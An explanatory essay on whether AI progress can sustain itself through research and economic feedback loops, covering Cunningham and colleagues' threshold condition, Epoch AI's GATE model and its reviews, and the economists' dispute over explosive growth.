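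The economic loop could matter more later. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could keep AI progress accelerating by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are judgments, but the ranking makes sense. If machines could do all the work of building chips and chip factories, twice as many machines could build twice as many chips without any new discoveries. However, the chip production loop is also the slowest, because factories take years to build.

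### When AI progress sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues write a similar condition for AI itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in the inputs that come from outside the loops, such as human researchers. Their condition with economic loops is, in words:

core research loop + economic loop through training compute and data + economic loop through research compute > 1

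In the core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. In the first economic loop, more capable AI raises output, which pays for more training compute and generates more data, and both make AI more capable. In the second economic loop, the extra output pays for experiments and for compute to run AI researchers, which leads to better algorithms.

Each link is an elasticity. If *C* is AI capability and *Y* is output, *C*→*Y* is the percentage rise in output when capability rises 1%. In symbols, the condition is:

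(*C*→*N*)(*A*→*C*) ÷ (1 − (*A*→*N*)) + (*C*→*Y*)[(*T*→*C*) + (*D*→*C*)] + (*A*→*C*)(*C*→*Y*)[(*X*→*N*) + (*K*→*N*)] ÷ (1 − (*A*→*N*)) > 1

*A* is the efficiency of algorithms and *N* is its yearly improvement. *T* is training compute, *D* is data, *X* is compute for experiments and *K* is compute for running AI researchers. If better algorithms make the next improvement harder to find, 1 − (*A*→*N*) is larger and both research loops are weaker. If AI has no effect on output, *C*→*Y* is zero and only the core loop remains.

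Cunningham and colleagues estimate only the core loop, both for simplicity and because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and set the return to research at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have grown about equally fast. A model gains about 6.5 points when the logarithm of its effective compute rises by 1, so the core loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, Anthropic would have had to get about 15% more research done by switching to it.

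They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, the core loop has roughly 60% of the strength it needs.

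Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same range. People do only part of the work in AI research, so even a fourfold gain for staff would raise total research effort less than fourfold.

The loop could also be closer to its threshold for other reasons. The 9% is an average, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, each of those points would have added 15% or more. The threshold could also be lower. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as one estimate suggests, while research effort only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining.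 The steady rise of the leading models' scores since 2024 is probably better evidence.

### The loop inside AI companies

The economic loops currently add almost nothing to this across the economy, because AI has had little measurable effect on output. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise their firm's output by 0.8% over the next three.

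That expectation gives a rough idea of how strong the economic loops are. If the leading models gain 14 points a year, a 0.8% rise in output over three years works out to about 0.02% per point. The estimate uses the same 6.5 points for compute, leaves out data, and assumes that compute makes up two-thirds of research spending. On those assumptions, the two economic loops together contribute about 0.002, far below the total of more than 1 that the condition requires. Even if AI added a full percentage point to economic growth every year, the two loops would contribute less than 0.01.

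Cunningham and colleagues point out that *Y* can also stand for the revenue of one AI company. A better model brings in more customers, and the company can use the added revenue to buy more chips and data without much effect on the prices of those inputs. They say this is self-evidently already happening and may accelerate AI progress without any large effect on GDP.

The same calculation gives a very different result for such a company. Its revenue might triple each year, or grow about 8% per point. If better models caused all of that growth, and the company's compute grew as fast as its revenue, the two economic loops would contribute about 0.85. With the core loop's 0.6, the total would be well above 1.

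That is probably too high, because some of the growth in revenue comes from customers learning to use existing models, and Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its spending on compute. If better models caused half of the revenue growth, and the core loop were as strong as METR's survey suggests, the total would be between about 0.6 and 0.7. These figures are rough, and Cunningham and colleagues leave a proper estimate that includes economic loops to future work. Still, the figures suggest that the economic loop inside AI companies could be about as strong as the core loop, so leaving it out may understate how close AI progress is to sustaining itself.

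However, the company's loop can't stay this strong indefinitely. Once AI's share of total spending stops rising, AI revenue can grow only as fast as output, and the loop has the same strength as the one for the whole economy.

AI could also become better at research without becoming much more useful elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Algorithms are relatively easy to test automatically, so AI may improve at developing them sooner than at running a hospital or a building site. Research could then speed up while output barely changed, and the economic loop would stay weak. The weak loop could eventually slow research too, if new algorithms were useful only with more compute than anyone could afford.

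### GATE's case for huge early investment

GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, simulates a loop in which spending on chips and research leads to more automation, automation raises output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. In the model, a planner who knows how AI will develop chooses how much to invest. The planner aims to maximize people's consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption.

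The planner invests heavily from the start. According to *GATE*, investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level when the model came out in March 2025. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that optimal investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The four big technology companies actually spent about $410 billion that year.

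GATE's figure is so large because so much work is left to automate. Workers worldwide earn roughly $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all of that work at little cost, bringing full automation forward by one year would be worth up to $50 trillion. Spending $25 trillion would then pay for itself if it brought full automation forward by six months.

The planner moves resources from ordinary capital into chip factories and data centres before output rises, because of what AI will produce later. In the identity *a* = *sY*/*c*, the investment share *s* jumps first, while output *Y* has hardly changed, so the initial surge in automation is not a wealth effect. Investors are now doing something similar, on a much smaller scale, by paying for data centres that AI revenue can't yet cover.

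Growth becomes important later in the simulation. By the time AI can do 30% of tasks, output may be growing more than 20% a year. At 20% growth, an AI budget that stays a constant share of output would double in less than four years, compared with 23 years at 3%. The wealth effect would then be one of the main reasons automation speeds up.

With its standard settings, GATE predicts that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They therefore tested three changes that should slow the predicted growth. In the first, investors capture only part of the benefit from AI research. In the second, investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks. In the third, workers who lose their jobs to AI never move to other tasks.

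With all three changes, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the fastest-growing East Asian economies grew in the twentieth century. Growth exceeded 30% a year around the point of full automation. The first two changes reduced the initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, and the uncertainty accounted for nearly all of that reduction.

Even 15% is far above what anyone invests. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, doubt that robots will be cheap, or be reluctant to believe in such a large change. They accept that investors may have noticed something the model gets wrong. They still think the result is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but note that AI's possible harms count against investing more.

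*GATE* assumes, probably wrongly, that AI can replace people in every task once there is enough compute. Many tasks would also need robots, and a society that had to build one for every cleaner and electrician would get much less from $25 trillion of chips.

### What GATE's reviewers objected to

Epoch AI asked the economist Ben Golub and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, to review GATE, and they criticised it from opposite directions.

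In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist praises how GATE treats computing, such as having better chips improve only new equipment while better software improves every machine already in use. But the economist questions GATE's assumption that the relationship between people and AI stays fixed. An AI system that handles routine work today makes experienced staff more valuable, but a later system might replace or supervise them. The economist warns that many of GATE's conclusions could change if this relationship did.

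The review also objects that a planner's choices are a poor guide to what companies would do. Companies ignore some of the benefits and dangers of their research, so they could invest too little or too much. They might overinvest for a while in the hope of winning a monopoly. The review recommends adding taxes and subsidies to the model to see how they affect investment. It also asks what would change if automation created new tasks, which GATE leaves out, or if software progress followed an S-shaped curve that looks exponential only at first.

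Greenblatt thought GATE's projections were too conservative. He thought it showed better than earlier models how automation earns money that pays for more chip factories. But he objected that its assumptions in effect exclude AI that is faster or better than people, and that it leaves out the compute companies use for research experiments. Very capable AI might, for instance, speed up the construction of chip factories, which would shorten the cycle of earning and reinvestment. The fastest scenarios on GATE's website were much slower than the one he considered most likely.

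The two reviews could both be right, because Greenblatt's objections are mostly about how quickly AI improves, and the economist's are mostly about how better AI affects output and who would pay for it. If both are right, AI would improve faster than GATE predicts, but the economic loop would be weaker.

### The dispute over explosive growth

In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu write that many people who work on AI expect it to change the world dramatically, while many economists doubt that it will greatly speed up growth. According to Potlogea and Ho, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years, while others think growth could exceed 30% a year.

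Sceptics mainly argue that the tasks people still do will hold back the rest, as in Jones and Tonetti's work on weak links. Suppose AI and people each account for half of all spending, and the two kinds of work are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If AI's output then rises tenfold while people's stays the same, AI work becomes so cheap that its share of spending falls to about 9%. Adding 1% more AI labour then raises total output by only 0.09%, compared with 0.5% before. Each round of investment in AI therefore pays for less of the next one.

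Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks like this are important, but reply that AI can also take over more tasks. If it learns new ones fast enough, its share of spending doesn't fall and growth can still be explosive. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI will learn new tasks faster than its existing work loses value. In GATE, AI eventually learns every task, which helps explain why bottlenecks have so little effect there. Tasks are also easier to substitute for each other under GATE's standard settings than in Jones and Tonetti's work, with an elasticity of about 0.6 instead of 0.3. However, Potlogea and Ho report that much stricter settings usually don't prevent a large acceleration.

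Checking AI's work may be one of the last tasks left to people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI did 99% of the work, the remaining 1%, essential human oversight, would prevent a singularity. Output could still grow a great deal without one. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, unlimited machine labour for tasks that make up 99% of spending would raise output about sevenfold.

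More money also may not buy the kind of AI that a task requires. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* criticises models in which enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In such a model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on the first GPT models. If weak researchers can't replace a strong one, a richer society could run a billion copies of an AI system and still not solve a problem too hard for any of them. The economic loop would help with such a problem only if the money also paid for training more capable systems.

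Existing technologies also give some reason for caution. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that better computer chips have long powered the tools engineers use to design the next chips. That loop helped sustain decades of progress, but growth in the wider economy didn't take off. For that to happen, a feedback loop has to overcome diminishing returns, and most are too weak to do so.

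A second objection is that the loop will be slow. Firms have to reorganise their work before AI raises output, and new power stations and chip factories take years to build. Delays don't change whether a loop can sustain itself, but they greatly affect when anyone would notice. Suppose each 1% rise in output pays for automation that raises output by a further 1.2%. The yearly gains double in about eight years if each round takes two years, and in about 38 if it takes ten, but they keep growing either way. Supporters of the explosive view can reply that software research doesn't have to wait for new factories, at least at first. In an August 2025 survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8%.

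Regulation and public opposition could also weaken the loop. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that projects worth $85 billion were cancelled over three years. That $85 billion is small compared with the $725 billion that the four big technology companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. Limits on how businesses use AI might matter more, because a company that can't sell its best model earns less and has less to spend on the next one. Even minor restrictions could slow AI progress this way, if progress continues to depend on buying more compute.

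The Foundation for American Innovation argues more generally that earlier reports on explosive growth are useful as thought experiments but limited in their methods. This seems fair for the exact dates and growth rates. It is less convincing as a reason to dismiss the possibility of explosive growth, because sceptics also base their forecasts on models, which depend on assumptions about how well AI will eventually be able to replace people. Potlogea and Ho reject near-certainty on either side, and would not put the chance of growth above 30% a year this century at less than 1% or more than 99%.
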